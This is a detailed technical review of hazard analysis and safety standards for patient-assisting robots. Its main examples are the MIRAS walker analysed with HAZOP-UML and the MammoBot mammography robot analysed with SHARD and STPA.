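ISO 13482 excludes medical robots, which matters for assistive machines that could be classed as medical or non-medical. A feeding or dressing robot tested against that standard may have to meet a different set of standards if its manufacturer starts to advertise it as compensating for a disability, even if the engineering stays the same.

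### Contact limits and the robot that has to hold on

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 was written to supplement it for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the latest edition of ISO 10218 as the first major revision since 2011. According to The Robot Report, this edition incorporates the collaborative robot requirements from ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218 covers only industrial environments, according to *Robotics* (2024) from DIN, the German standards body.

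Stefanakos and colleagues call MammoBot "conceptually aligned" with the safety principles in both documents, such as protective stops and interlocks. Those principles transfer fairly well, but the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are harder to reuse.

The limits give a maximum force and pressure for each area of the body. They are generally twice as high for a brief knock from which the person can recoil as for contact that traps a body part against something. Researchers based the pressure limits on tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain. The limits suit a factory worker who bumps into a robot by accident and then either moves away or is released once the robot detects the contact.

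A robot that supports a patient touches her deliberately and continuously. MammoBot has to hold a patient through three standard imaging views, plus any repeats. Pressure that causes no pain in the first second can restrict blood flow or damage skin over several minutes, and a pain-onset threshold doesn't account for either effect. The patient may also have fragile skin, brittle bones or reduced sensation, and by definition she has less strength to pull away than the volunteers did.

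After trials with a 50-kilogram mannequin, the MammoBot team concluded that a robot arm needs a payload of 8 to 14 kilograms, depending on the patient's weight and need for support. Holding up 14 kilograms takes about 137 newtons, and ISO/TS 15066 allows 150 newtons when a robot traps a person's upper arm. Ordinary support could therefore come close to the limit for an industrial accident. Staying under that limit wouldn't show that the patient can tolerate the force for the length of an examination.

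Reducing the force, the usual remedy for a collaborative robot, could make matters worse, because a patient who gets too little support may fall. A factory robot that touches someone unexpectedly can generally stop or back away safely, but a robot that responds by letting go of a patient may injure them.

MammoBot has a protective stop, which prevents movement while the system keeps monitoring, and a separate emergency stop, which disables the actuators. An assessor would want to know whether the disabled arms lock in place or sag under the patient's weight. At the end of a session, the arms become compliant for a few seconds until staff take over, so the assessor would also ask what happens if the staff are late.

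A manufacturer can still use the industrial limits for accidental contact, such as when the arm strikes a patient's face while moving into position. For the hold, the manufacturer needs limits based on clinical knowledge and measurements on people like the intended patients. It also needs evidence that the robot keeps its hold after a fault, which relates to essential performance under IEC 60601-1.

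### Where health authorities expect a safety case

The FDA became interested in safety cases because of problems with infusion pumps. It had received many reports of injuries and recalls involving software errors, confusing controls, failed alarms, broken parts and flat batteries, and believed that better design work could have prevented many of them. Weinstock and Goodenough worked with FDA staff and device makers to find out what an assurance case for such a pump might look like.

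The safety case is for an imaginary pump, to avoid revealing any company's secrets, and only the part about programming the pump is written out. Its top claim is "The GIP (generic infusion pump) is safe for use on patients". Below that, malfunctions, which are left undeveloped, are separated from mistakes in entering the drug, dose or patient's details. The argument about entry mistakes is that a barcode reader removes some, the keypad's layout makes others less likely, and a caregiver checks the settings against the prescription.

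Some of this evidence comes from outside the pump, including hospital procedures, staff training records and a log of programming errors that the chief nurse reviews at least monthly. A separate assumption is that the pump can't detect when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. A robot such as MammoBot would need similar entries, because its safety depends partly on what the radiographer does. The manufacturer can't supply training records from a hospital it hasn't sold to yet, so it has to state what it is relying on the hospital to provide.

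Weinstock and Goodenough expected assurance cases to make FDA reviews quicker and more accurate, but they didn't time any reviews. The FDA then tried the approach with manufacturers, according to its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), before recommending it in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The recommendation applies to manufacturers who want to show that a new or modified pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

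The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA states that "should" in it means "suggested or recommended, but not required". It doesn't prescribe a notation, but it names four broad hazards that every case should address: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination and traumatic injury. It also gives example causes, many of which robot engineers would recognise, such as warnings so frequent that users ignore them.

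The FDA recommends more than an ordinary risk management file contains. It advises manufacturers to include a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and to justify the criteria they used to judge their safety measures. FDA reviewers also use reports from pumps already on the market to check the arguments.

The FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2026. It covers only infusion pumps, so the maker of a patient-support robot can't assume that a reviewer will want a safety case or know how to use one. The FDA offers meetings before submission and reports that pump manufacturers have benefited from discussing their safety cases early. A robot maker could use such a meeting to ask whether the reviewer will want one.

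England expects a safety case for a much wider range of products. For health IT systems, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, at present a registered health or care professional, to oversee the work. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* contrasts the risk management file, which is mainly for manufacturers and regulators, with the hazard log and clinical safety case report that a manufacturer prepares under DCB0129. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one approval process in which a supplier must submit the log and the report for review before NHS England authorises a release.

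Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of these standards, according to supporting information from NHS England, although the consultation questionnaire in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* calls them "mandatory". Parliament later provided for a duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025, and extended it to IT providers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. Meanwhile, NHS buyers routinely check for DCB0129 compliance, so a supplier without a safety case may lose the sale whatever the legal duty.

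It isn't settled how far this will apply to robots. NHS England extended the standards to medical devices in 2018, but its latest consultation asked whether they should apply to medical devices at all. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England has not yet finalised the revised text. A British team whose robot displays "posture stable" on a radiographer's screen would do well to ask the hospital's clinical safety officer now whether that display brings the robot within the standards, and whose safety case should cover it.

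## Finding hazards by applying guide words to a model of the task

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards but does not prescribe a method. Many teams meet and ask experienced people what could go wrong. This is quick and often productive, but people think most readily of accidents they have already seen, and a new kind of robot has no accident record. A Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) makes the search more systematic by having the team apply a fixed list of prompts to a description of the system.

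Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the 1960s. They took one pipe on the plant drawing, noted the intended flow rate of the liquid in it, and combined "flow" with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "No flow" might lead them to a blocked pipe or a failed pump, and "reverse flow" to a tank filling with something that should never enter it. For each deviation, they asked what could cause it, what would follow and what to do about it. Many combinations revealed no hazard, but the team had to consider each one before dismissing it.

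Other fields have since adapted the idea. Stefanakos and colleagues analysed MammoBot partly with SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, and Menon and colleagues borrowed HAZOP's structured group work for their study of ethical hazards. HAZOP-UML, from LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, applies guide words to diagrams of what a robot and a person do together. It uses use case diagrams, sequence diagrams and state machines, which are three of the 13 diagram types in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a graphical notation from software engineering. Doctors can follow simple versions of these, and a team can draw the first two before designing the robot.

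### The MIRAS walker

Do Hoang (2015), in *Analyse et justification de la sécurité de systèmes robotiques en interaction physique*, applied the method to MIRAS (Multimodal Interactive Robot for Assistance in Strolling). A robot company, two research laboratories, and hospitals in Toulouse and the Paris area worked on the project from 2009 to 2012 to help older people who have trouble with walking and orientation.

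The typical example was a trip to the toilet. A patient who can't get out of an armchair or cross the room alone has to call a carer, who does little more than offer support. The MIRAS robot was meant to come when called, help the patient up by moving its base and arms, and support them as they walked. It would also monitor the patient and alert staff to fatigue, poor posture or a fall.

The first prototype had no seat. After an early risk analysis, the researchers recommended adding one so that patients could rest when tired or sit and wait if the robot broke down. They also proposed motorising the seat to help patients sit down and stand up. The seat introduced a new hazard, since a patient can fall off it, so the next analysis had to cover that too.

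### Describing the task

The analyst starts with the care that patients already receive. *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots* describes a preliminary hazard analysis of the application without a robot. This helps separate the falls that any frail person risks from those a robot might add.

The analyst then divides the robot's work into use cases, each describing one goal that a person wants to achieve with the robot, such as standing up. Each use case has a sheet listing the conditions that must hold before the task starts (preconditions), throughout it (invariants) and once it has succeeded (postconditions). The sheet for standing up from the robot's own seat, numbered UC12, reads roughly as follows.

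| Kind of condition | Conditions for UC12 |
| --- | --- |
| Preconditions | The patient is sitting on the seat. The batteries hold enough charge for this task and for sitting down again. |
| Invariants | The patient's physiological readings stay acceptable. The robot's base does not move. |
| Postconditions | The patient is standing and facing the robot. The robot is ready to walk. |

Do Hoang found that experts tended to volunteer invariants at this early stage, many of them about safety. One of her examples limits the robot's speed to 20 centimetres per second. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS drew the models. The hospital doctors and the engineers developing the robot's functions checked them.

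The analyst can't apply guide words to a condition that is missing from the sheet. Mahdi, Buchner and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Rollator Assistance for Sit-to-Stand Transfers in Older Adults with Mobility Challenges*, tested the SkyWalker, a more recent robotic walker with powered handles that help people rise. One of the seven patients they enrolled from a rehabilitation hospital withdrew while getting used to the robot because the patient couldn't stand up. The UC12 sheet has no precondition that the patient can stand with the robot's help. If it did, the analyst would have to consider what happens when the robot starts lifting somebody who can't.

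### Applying guide words to the conditions

Six guide words apply to every condition on a sheet. The examples below are invented and all concern the condition that the battery holds enough charge.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No/none | Nothing evaluates the condition, so it could be true or false | The robot starts lifting without checking the battery |
| Other than | The robot takes a false condition to be true, or a true one to be false | A faulty gauge shows plenty of charge when the battery is nearly empty |
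| As well as | The condition holds, but so does something unexpected | The battery is full, and the robot is still plugged into its charger |
| Part of | The robot evaluates only part of the condition | The robot allows for the lift but not for helping the patient sit down again |
| Early | The robot evaluates the condition too soon | The robot checks the battery in the morning and lifts in the afternoon |
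| Late | The robot evaluates the condition too late | The robot checks the battery when the patient is already half standing |

The use case for the ordinary lift from a chair or bed, UC02, has nine conditions. Applying six guide words to each gives 9 × 6 = 54 combinations. The number of rows can be higher, because one guide word may produce several deviations for the same condition. For example, "other than" covers mistakes in both directions. MIRAS's use cases had 45 conditions in total, which would give 270 combinations, and the analyst considered 317 deviations.

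The analyst fills in a row of the hazard analysis table for each deviation that makes sense. They record the effect on the task separately from the effect on people, and rate the severity for the worst case. The results can vary a lot, as in Do Hoang's rows for the first precondition of UC12, which is that the patient is sitting on the seat.

The guide word "no" covers the case where the robot wrongly detects somebody on the seat and starts to raise it. Do Hoang rated the severity as nil, because the robot only does something nobody asked for, but suggested a pressure sensor on the seat anyway. "Other than" covers the case where the patient is on the seat and the robot hasn't detected them. The robot is in the wrong mode, so its base may move and make the patient fall. She rated this as serious and recommended that the robot verify the patient's position before every lift.

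The guide word "as well as" produced nothing for this condition, but "part of" suggested a patient who is sitting badly when the robot starts to lift. A possible cause was that the patient weighed too little for the robot to detect the problem. Do Hoang therefore recommended a latch to hold the seat level and added a reminder to find out the patients' weights. An analyst can't settle a question like that at a desk. An analyst who assumes a weight to continue the analysis adds the assumption to a list for the doctors to confirm.

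### From the battery to a recommendation

Guiochet's 2016 paper applies the guide words "no" and "other than" to the battery condition in UC02. One of the more serious rows for that use case, UC02.15, covers the robot starting to lift when the charge is too low. If the power runs out partway through, the patient is left between sitting and standing, a hard position for someone with weak legs to hold.

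The analyst links this row to hazard HN6, in which the robot unbalances the patient and causes a fall, with a severity of "severe". The row also produces Rec2, which recommends calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and having the robot display the average battery time left. The worst case is the right one to calculate because lifting a heavy patient who needs two attempts could use far more charge than an average lift.

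Rec2 carries the labels HN6 and UC02.15, so an engineer can find out years later why the power consumption was measured. Someone who starts from HN6 will also find Rec22, which requires the robot to send a regular signal to the staff's control panel and the panel to raise an alarm if the signal stops.

A hazard as broad as HN6 appears many times in an analysis. In MIRAS, it appeared 51 times for use cases, 37 times for sequence diagrams and 10 times for the state machine. These counts depend on how finely the analyst divides the task, so they don't measure how likely the fall is.

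### Messages between the patient and the robot

A use case sheet gives the conditions around a task but not the order of events within it, which a sequence diagram shows. The diagram has a vertical line for each participant, with time running downwards, and arrows between the lines for messages. In HAZOP-UML a message can be a button press, a spoken word, a gesture or physical contact. The team can draw an arrow for "pause the robot" before deciding whether the patient will press a button or raise a hand.

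The analyst draws at least one diagram for the normal course of each task and more for the most relevant alternatives. One of the MIRAS diagrams shows the patient letting go of the handles halfway through standing up.

The guide words then apply to five attributes of each message: its order among the other messages, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and its parameters, such as a speed or force. There are 29 combinations of guide word and attribute. "Reverse" applied to order covers two messages that arrive in the wrong order, for example if the robot begins to lift before the patient has taken hold of the handles. "More" applied to a parameter covers a force that is too high.

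Many of the resulting recommendations concern timing and force. According to Do Hoang, the team had to coordinate the lowering of the handles with the patient's movement when sitting down. The motor in the seat must not push so hard that it "ejects" the patient. The wheels must stay locked for a minimum time during the lift. They must unlock before a maximum time, but only after the robot has checked the patient's position. The upper limit is presumably there because a patient who expects to walk away may push against a walker whose wheels are still locked.

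Not every combination is relevant to every robot. Guiochet reports that the guide words about senders and receivers were useless for a factory robot that worked with a single person, because a message had no other possible recipient. He kept them in the method for projects where several robots communicate.

### States and the changes between them

A state machine shows the states a robot can be in and what makes it change from one to another. The simplified diagram for MIRAS has nine states and 19 transitions between them. The states include waiting, standing up, walking, sitting down and alert. A transition may need an event, such as the patient pressing a button, and a condition, such as the patient's posture being stable. It may also trigger an action.

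Here "other than" applied to the destination covers cases where the robot goes into the wrong mode, for instance starting to walk when it should be helping the patient to sit. "Late" applied to an action covers a robot that changes mode on time but responds too slowly to match what the patient is doing.

Do Hoang recorded the results for each guide word separately. The analyst considered 385 deviations of the state machine, of which 215 had a meaningful interpretation and 161 led to a recommendation. Guiochet's 2016 paper and a summary table in the thesis both give 215 as the number of deviations "analysed", which would make the analysis look smaller and more productive than it was. The figures here come from the thesis's detailed table because its rows add up to all three totals.

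The same table shows which guide words were useful. "Other than" made sense for all 17 conditions in the diagram, while "early" made sense for none of them. "More" and "less" each produced one meaningful deviation from 19 actions.

Analysing the state machine revealed no new hazards, but it did reveal new ways of reaching known ones, including 32 more routes to HN4, in which a patient falls and the alarm comes late or never. It also produced 161 deviations with a recommendation, slightly more than the 157 from use cases and sequence diagrams combined. A team that is short of time and wants only a list of hazards could leave the state machine until last, but skipping it would lose a good deal of advice about how to prevent them.

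### The work involved on three robots

The Toulouse researchers also used HAZOP-UML on two industrial robots, one each from the European research projects PHRIENDS and SAPHARI. The first robot was an arm on a mobile base that exchanged objects with a factory worker, who could touch the arm to stop it. The second carried boxes of parts between shelves and workstations in an area that people could enter freely. When it got into difficulty, a worker could guide it by hand.

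The following figures cover use cases and sequence diagrams only, because the researchers analysed a state machine only for MIRAS.

| | MIRAS | PHRIENDS | SAPHARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions in use cases | 45 | 39 | 54 |
| Messages in sequence diagrams | 52 | 91 | 122 |
| Deviations analysed | 993 | 1,694 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 297 | 768 | 152 |
| Deviations leading to a recommendation | 157 | 394 | 86 |
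| Hazards found | 16 | 21 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, and the analysts revised their tables two or three times. In a conventional HAZOP, a group of specialists must meet repeatedly. In HAZOP-UML, the specialists put much of their knowledge into the diagrams beforehand, so one analyst can do most of the analysis alone and then bring them the results. Guiochet says that engineers from several fields learned the method in a few days.

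Half a person-month is roughly 75 hours, which allows less than two minutes for each of SAPHARI's 2,520 deviations. An analyst can work that fast only by dismissing most of them almost immediately, and the SAPHARI analyst interpreted only 6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for MIRAS and 45 per cent for PHRIENDS.

It isn't clear why these rates differ so much. The robots, their diagrams and the analysts were all different. The analyst was a postdoctoral researcher on MIRAS, an engineer on PHRIENDS and a doctoral student on SAPHARI. Nobody had two analysts work separately on the same robot, so we can't tell from the figures how far the results depend on the analyst. A long table is a poor measure of a thorough search, since SAPHARI had the fewest interpreted deviations and the most hazards.

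The diagrams help when the design changes because each deviation belongs to a particular element, so the analyst can find the rows that a change affects. Do Hoang reports that the tasks or specifications changed several times and that the team could update its tables very quickly. During the three projects, the analysts had to compare spreadsheets with diagrams by hand. LAAS-CNRS built software that generated the tables from the diagrams but no longer supports it. The laboratory has transferred the method to industry, including the French company Sterela.

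Language models could take over some of the repetitive work. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used multi-step prompts and worked examples to get a model to support the early stages of a HAZOP on a portable water production system. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompting, field-specific training and stronger reasoning to make such studies more reliable. Models have improved quickly since these studies. Neither study involved a robot that touches patients, and someone would still have to ask the hospital for the patients' weights.

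### Comparison with a workshop

The MIRAS workshop was a preliminary hazard analysis held over several meetings. Do Hoang compared its results with those of HAZOP-UML, using a list of 15 hazards. A sixteenth hazard, HN14, concerned using the walker as a wheelchair, which was outside the project's scope.

According to her table, the preliminary analysis identified 8 of the 15 hazards and HAZOP-UML identified all 15. The workshop participants thought of the physical dangers the robot itself poses to the patient: a trapped limb, a collision, a loss of balance, a fall caused by the robot, or a fall from its seat. They also thought of poor posture, fatigue and a total loss of power.

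The seven hazards they missed had more to do with monitoring and with other people. These included all three hazards involving alarms: a fall with no timely alarm, a physiological problem with no timely alarm, and false alarms frequent enough to be hazardous. The others were a fall that the robot didn't cause, a failure to switch to a safe mode, a collision with someone other than the patient, and the obstruction of medical staff. An analyst who goes through the task step by step is more likely to find these hazards, because they have to draw an arrow for the alarm message and then ask what happens if it never arrives.

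The text of the thesis is less favorable to HAZOP-UML than its table. It names only two hazards that HAZOP-UML alone identified: the fall that the robot didn't cause and the collision with another person. Do Hoang doesn't explain the difference.

She acknowledges that the comparison may look biased, because the team did the preliminary analysis first and it "inevitably influenced" the HAZOP-UML study. But she points out that guide words led directly to every hazard that both methods found. HAZOP-UML would plausibly have found them anyway, though an analyst who already knows about trapped limbs will recognise that hazard more easily in a table row. A fairer test would have two teams each apply one of the methods to the same robot without conferring.

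Another weakness of the list of 15 hazards is that the team extracted it from the HAZOP-UML tables. HAZOP-UML was therefore bound to score 15 out of 15, and a hazard that both methods missed would not appear on the list. The comparison is decent evidence that guide words find hazards a meeting overlooks, but it can't show what proportion of MIRAS's real hazards either method found.

Guiochet accepts that nobody can formally prove the guide words sufficient, so a table with only harmless rows is weak evidence that a design is safe. Showing that a design is unsafe is much easier, because one credible route to a fall is enough. *A UML-based method for risk analysis of human-robot interactions*, an early paper on the method, reports that the analysis gave "conclusive evidence that the modeled systems were not safe" for both a mobile robot with an arm and a robotic walker.

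### What the diagrams leave out

Do Hoang leaves dangers such as electric shock to existing standards and treats HAZOP-UML as an early step, with other techniques required afterwards. An engineer who needs the probability that two parts fail together still has to draw a fault tree.

The diagrams and tables also don't explicitly include surrounding conditions such as lighting, a wet floor or a rug. Guiochet notes that the same scenario could have different deviations and consequences in bright or dim light. A walker that finds its patient easily in daylight might struggle at night, when an older person is quite likely to need the toilet. An analyst can add a precondition such as "the room is lit", but no guide word prompts for lighting, so somebody has to think of it first.

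Finally, deciding what to call a hazard takes expertise. A single row may describe a robot that misreads a sensor, a lift that starts at the wrong time and a patient who falls, and any of these could count as a potential source of harm. The researchers generally took the effect on people as the hazard. Applied strictly, this rule would have made every fall the same hazard, but they separated falls that could happen with any walker (HN2), falls with a late or missing alarm (HN4) and falls that the robot causes (HN6). Engineers would address the first with training or supervision, the second with a more reliable alarm and the third with changes to the robot's movement.

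Another analyst could reasonably have grouped the same rows into 10 hazards or 25. The totals for the three robots are therefore hard to compare, and a reviewer checking whether the team looked carefully will learn more from reading some of the rows than from the totals.

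## Finding unsafe timing and human error with SHARD and STPA

Many of the recommendations for the MIRAS walker concerned timing, such as when its wheels should unlock. Timing is also a recurring difficulty with MammoBot, whose arms must hold a patient steady while a radiographer takes an X-ray, because the radiographer, the patient and the software can each act a little too soon. Stefanakos and colleagues looked for such errors using Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

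### A robot that has to keep touching the patient

A standard mammogram includes three views. For the view from above, the patient faces the machine with her body upright. For the two oblique views, one for each side, she leans with an arm raised so that the image includes the armpit and chest muscle. MammoBot is for patients who can't hold these positions themselves.

In the researchers' example, the patient, Alex, uses a wheelchair. The radiographer and a carer help her get close to the right position, and the radiographer places MammoBot's two supports under her arms. The robot then eases her into position for each view. The radiographer makes small corrections by remote control, takes the X-ray and checks the image, then asks Alex whether she is happy to continue before the robot moves her again.

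A sensor at each robot wrist measures force and twist, and the controller uses the readings to apply just enough support. Thermal cameras estimate the patient's posture from her body heat. The team chose them over ordinary cameras to protect her privacy.

MammoBot has to touch the patient throughout, so it can't stop on contact as a factory robot would. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* points out that even an emergency stop could hurt someone a robot is dressing or helping to balance. MammoBot therefore needs rules for when to move, hold or let go, depending on what the patient and radiographer are doing.

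### The workflow behind both analyses

The team drew up those rules from a UML activity diagram of the whole session, which resembles a flow chart. They developed the diagram in workshops and meetings with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility, including representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity.

The robot works in eight stages: it starts up and checks itself, identifies which view comes next, determines the patient's posture, plans a path for the arms, moves them, makes fine adjustments, holds still for the X-ray and releases the patient. There are ten decision points between these stages, such as "Posture detected?" and "Patient OK?". If posture detection fails, for example, the robot tries again instead of planning a movement.

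### SHARD's five guide words

SHARD, the version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, originally dealt with faults in the information passed between parts of a system, such as a sensor reading that arrives late or has the wrong value. Stefanakos and colleagues reworded its five guide words to apply to a "robotic service", meaning any sensing, decision or movement that supports a person. The table shows the results of applying each guide word to the X-ray stage.

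| Guide word | Meaning for a robotic service | Deviation at the X-ray stage | Hazard level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The service doesn't happen when needed | Nobody triggers the X-ray, or the machine fails to take it | Medium |
| Commission | The service happens without a valid trigger | An accidental input or stray signal triggers the X-ray | High |
| Early | The service happens too soon | The X-ray happens before the patient and arms are steady | High |
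| Late | The service happens too late | The patient tires or moves before the X-ray | Medium |
| Value | The data or physical output is wrong | The machine uses the wrong exposure settings | High |

For each deviation, the team also recorded possible causes, effects, means of detection and a design recommendation. An early X-ray could result from a faulty interlock or from software that wrongly registers everything as ready. The image may be too poor to use, and the patient would need a second dose of radiation. The team recommended allowing the exposure only after verifying that the patient is steady and ready and that the radiographer has confirmed it.

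Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts applied the guide words to the 18 actions and decisions in the diagram. They left out 13 of the 90 possible combinations, mostly because "early" and "late" add little to a yes-or-no decision. For example, a late answer to "Posture detected?" shows up as a missing one.

The team sorted the remaining 77 deviations into four levels. It rated 33 as high, meaning a credible path to patient harm, unsafe movement, unintended exposure or operation outside safety limits. It rated 19 as medium, 11 as low and 14 as "annoyance", a level for delays, frustration and mild anxiety.

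Early deviations are generally rated as more serious than late ones. Of the 12 early deviations, 7 are rated high and none is an annoyance, while 10 of the 14 late ones are annoyances and only 2 are high. A robot that waits too long usually leaves the patient uncomfortable, but one that acts too soon may move or X-ray somebody who isn't ready. The two late deviations rated high are slow detection of a fault and a slow response to a stop request, because the arms keep moving during the delay. MammoBot should therefore stop quickly but take its time before starting an action.

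### How STPA finds unsafe commands

A SHARD analyst looks for departures from the planned workflow. An accident can also happen when everybody follows the plan and every part works, because a command that is usually right is wrong in the circumstances. STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore treats safety as a control problem. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides the method into four steps.

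The analyst begins with unacceptable losses, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient without enough support.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands whom and how feedback returns. A simple version for the X-ray stage might have the radiographer at the top, MammoBot's software below her, and the arms and X-ray machine below that. Each controller, human or machine, has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls, which can be wrong. The software may record the patient as still when she has begun to sway, and the radiographer may think the software has finished checking when it hasn't.

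In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. The examples below, for the command to take the X-ray, are invented.

| Kind | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The radiographer takes the X-ray while the patient is swaying |
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The radiographer is distracted, and the patient tires in a position she can barely hold |
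| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The radiographer takes the X-ray before the software has checked the patient's posture |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The exposure ends early and needs repeating, or continues and gives too much radiation |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. Where the controller is a person, Stefanakos and colleagues list three common causes: missing, late or unclear feedback; a mistaken idea of what the system is doing; and errors in procedures or instructions. The radiographer might take the X-ray early because the screen still shows a five-second-old reading of "stable". She might also think that "posture detected" means "posture stable".

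The main reason to find these causes is that they need different remedies. Removing old readings from the screen deals with the first, and clearer wording deals with the second. A constraint such as "The system accepts an exposure command only while a current reading shows the patient to be steady" protects against both.

### Radiographer and patient errors

The MammoBot team adapted STPA considerably. They used SHARD for technical faults and STPA only for people's commands and actions. They placed each unsafe action under one of the eight workflow stages, and their paper contains no control structure diagram.

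The analysis found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high. The radiographer's unsafe actions included skipping warnings at start-up, approving a movement plan without checking its safety margins and failing to notice discomfort. The patient's included moving unexpectedly, misunderstanding an instruction and not reporting pain. Errors by both people were concentrated in two tasks, determining the patient's posture and moving the arms.

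Considering the radiographer and the patient separately makes it easier to choose a remedy. A radiographer can learn the system over hundreds of sessions and may come to trust it too much. A patient attends routine screening once every three years, so she will probably be unfamiliar with the robot each time. The team therefore proposed clearer displays and staged confirmations for the radiographer, and simple instructions and a low-effort stop signal for the patient.

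The team also listed seven common user errors that can happen at any stage:

- missing or forgetting a step
- receiving unclear feedback
- misreading the system's status
- acting too early or too late
- trusting the automation too much
- having physical or cognitive limits that make the system hard to use
- misunderstanding an instruction

"User error" is a poor name for some of these. Unclear feedback is a design fault, and a patient with a weak voice needs a different way to stop the robot. The team treated them as design problems, with measures such as enforced sequences and explicit status indicators, rather than relying on training alone.

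Their emphasis on interaction fits experience with other radiation equipment. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a report by American medical physicists that workflow and process caused more radiotherapy errors than equipment and software did.

### From an early X-ray to requirement R24

The team began with 19 requirements for MammoBot, then refined all of them and added eight more after the analyses. They credit 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These figures mostly reflect how the team divided the work, because they never used STPA to look for technical faults.

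R24 is one of seven requirements that both methods supported. SHARD supports it through the early X-ray described above, and STPA through unsafe control action UCA28, which corresponds to a radiographer triggering the exposure before verifying that the patient is steady. The STPA table lists a rushed workflow as the cause and unnecessary radiation as the effect, and recommends locking the exposure until the patient's posture is stable.

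R24 keeps the X-ray locked until four conditions hold at the same time: the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient assents and the radiographer confirms. If a rushed radiographer presses the button too soon, nothing will happen. Testers can check the basic logic fully, because four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, and just one should unlock the X-ray.

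They would need more detail to test the rest. R24 doesn't specify how little the patient must move, or for how long, before her posture counts as stable. It also needs to define "simultaneously", because a patient who says "yes" moves her chest as she speaks. In practice, the system would probably have to accept an answer from a few seconds earlier, and somebody would have to set the time limit.

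The patient may also move after the lock opens. The STPA table recommends aborting on involuntary movement, and requirement R23 calls for a new check of posture and readiness after any unexpected movement before an exposure resumes. None of the 27 requirements specifies how quickly the exposure must end.

Like the two-second wait in the earlier X-ray example, R24 may make another hazard more likely. Each extra confirmation keeps the patient in a tiring position longer, and SHARD's "late" deviation for this stage describes a patient who tires or moves before the X-ray. If she moves, the lock closes and the checks start again. A usability study could measure how long the checks take and how many patients fail them, so that the team could adjust the threshold or find a faster way to confirm.

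Extra checks are a common response to hazard analysis. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 studies and found that most of the recommended measures increased the department's workload. Changes to procedures appeared in 62 per cent of the studies and additional checks in 54 per cent. Very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error.

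### Gaps in the MammoBot analysis

An engineer using these results in a safety case will have trouble tracing some requirements back to the analysis behind them. The requirements table shows whether SHARD, STPA or both led to R24, but it doesn't identify the rows of the analysis, so the reader has to connect R24 to UCA28 by comparing their contents. The MIRAS recommendations, by contrast, carried labels for their hazards and table rows. One worked example in the paper also cites R7 and R10 for smooth arm movement and control by the radiographer, but in the paper's table those requirements concern body geometry and patient fatigue. The correct numbers seem to be R11 and R17.

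Some of the new requirements overlap with the refined ones. The refined R16 already blocks the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready. The new R24 adds the radiographer's confirmation and replaces "readiness" with "assent". Merging the two would be safer, because nearly identical rules can become inconsistent when somebody edits only one of them.

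The severity ratings are qualitative and not always consistent. Failing to request a retake when an image is too poor for diagnosis is rated high, but ending the session before taking all the required images is rated low. Both could leave a radiologist without the image that shows a tumour. The scale is supposed to measure how severe and immediate the consequences are, but the team may also have considered likelihood, thinking that somebody would notice a missing image more easily than a poor one.

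The workflow is also a model, built from expert knowledge before anyone could watch radiographers use the robot with patients. Nobody knows how often they would skip a warning or confirm too soon, so the analysis is useful for deciding what to test but is a weak basis for estimating risk.

### SHARD and STPA on a dressing robot

Before the MammoBot study, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had combined SHARD and STPA in the same way for a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people put on a jacket or surgical gown. They reported 105 hazards from using SHARD on the robot's errors and 41 from using STPA on the user's.

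The main risks to the user came from someone losing balance or becoming tangled in the garment, the user or another person blocking the robot's path, and the user moving suddenly, losing concentration or changing their mind. Any of these can happen at almost any point during dressing.

One researcher carried out the analyses and another assessed what they might have missed. The second researcher concluded that the methods might not fully cover the timing of joint actions, the behaviour of other people or pets nearby, and the effects of long-term use. To address long-term use, the paper proposes a new guide word, "periodically". An analyst who applied it might realise that frequent help with dressing could make a person more dependent.

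The doubt about timing seems to conflict with the MammoBot study, in which timing errors were among the most prominent results, but differences between the two tasks may explain this. A mammogram has distinct steps, so an analyst can sensibly ask whether the X-ray came before the posture check. When a person pushes an arm into a sleeve while a robot pulls the sleeve up, both adjust continuously, so "early" and "late" only crudely describe how their movements could become uncoordinated.

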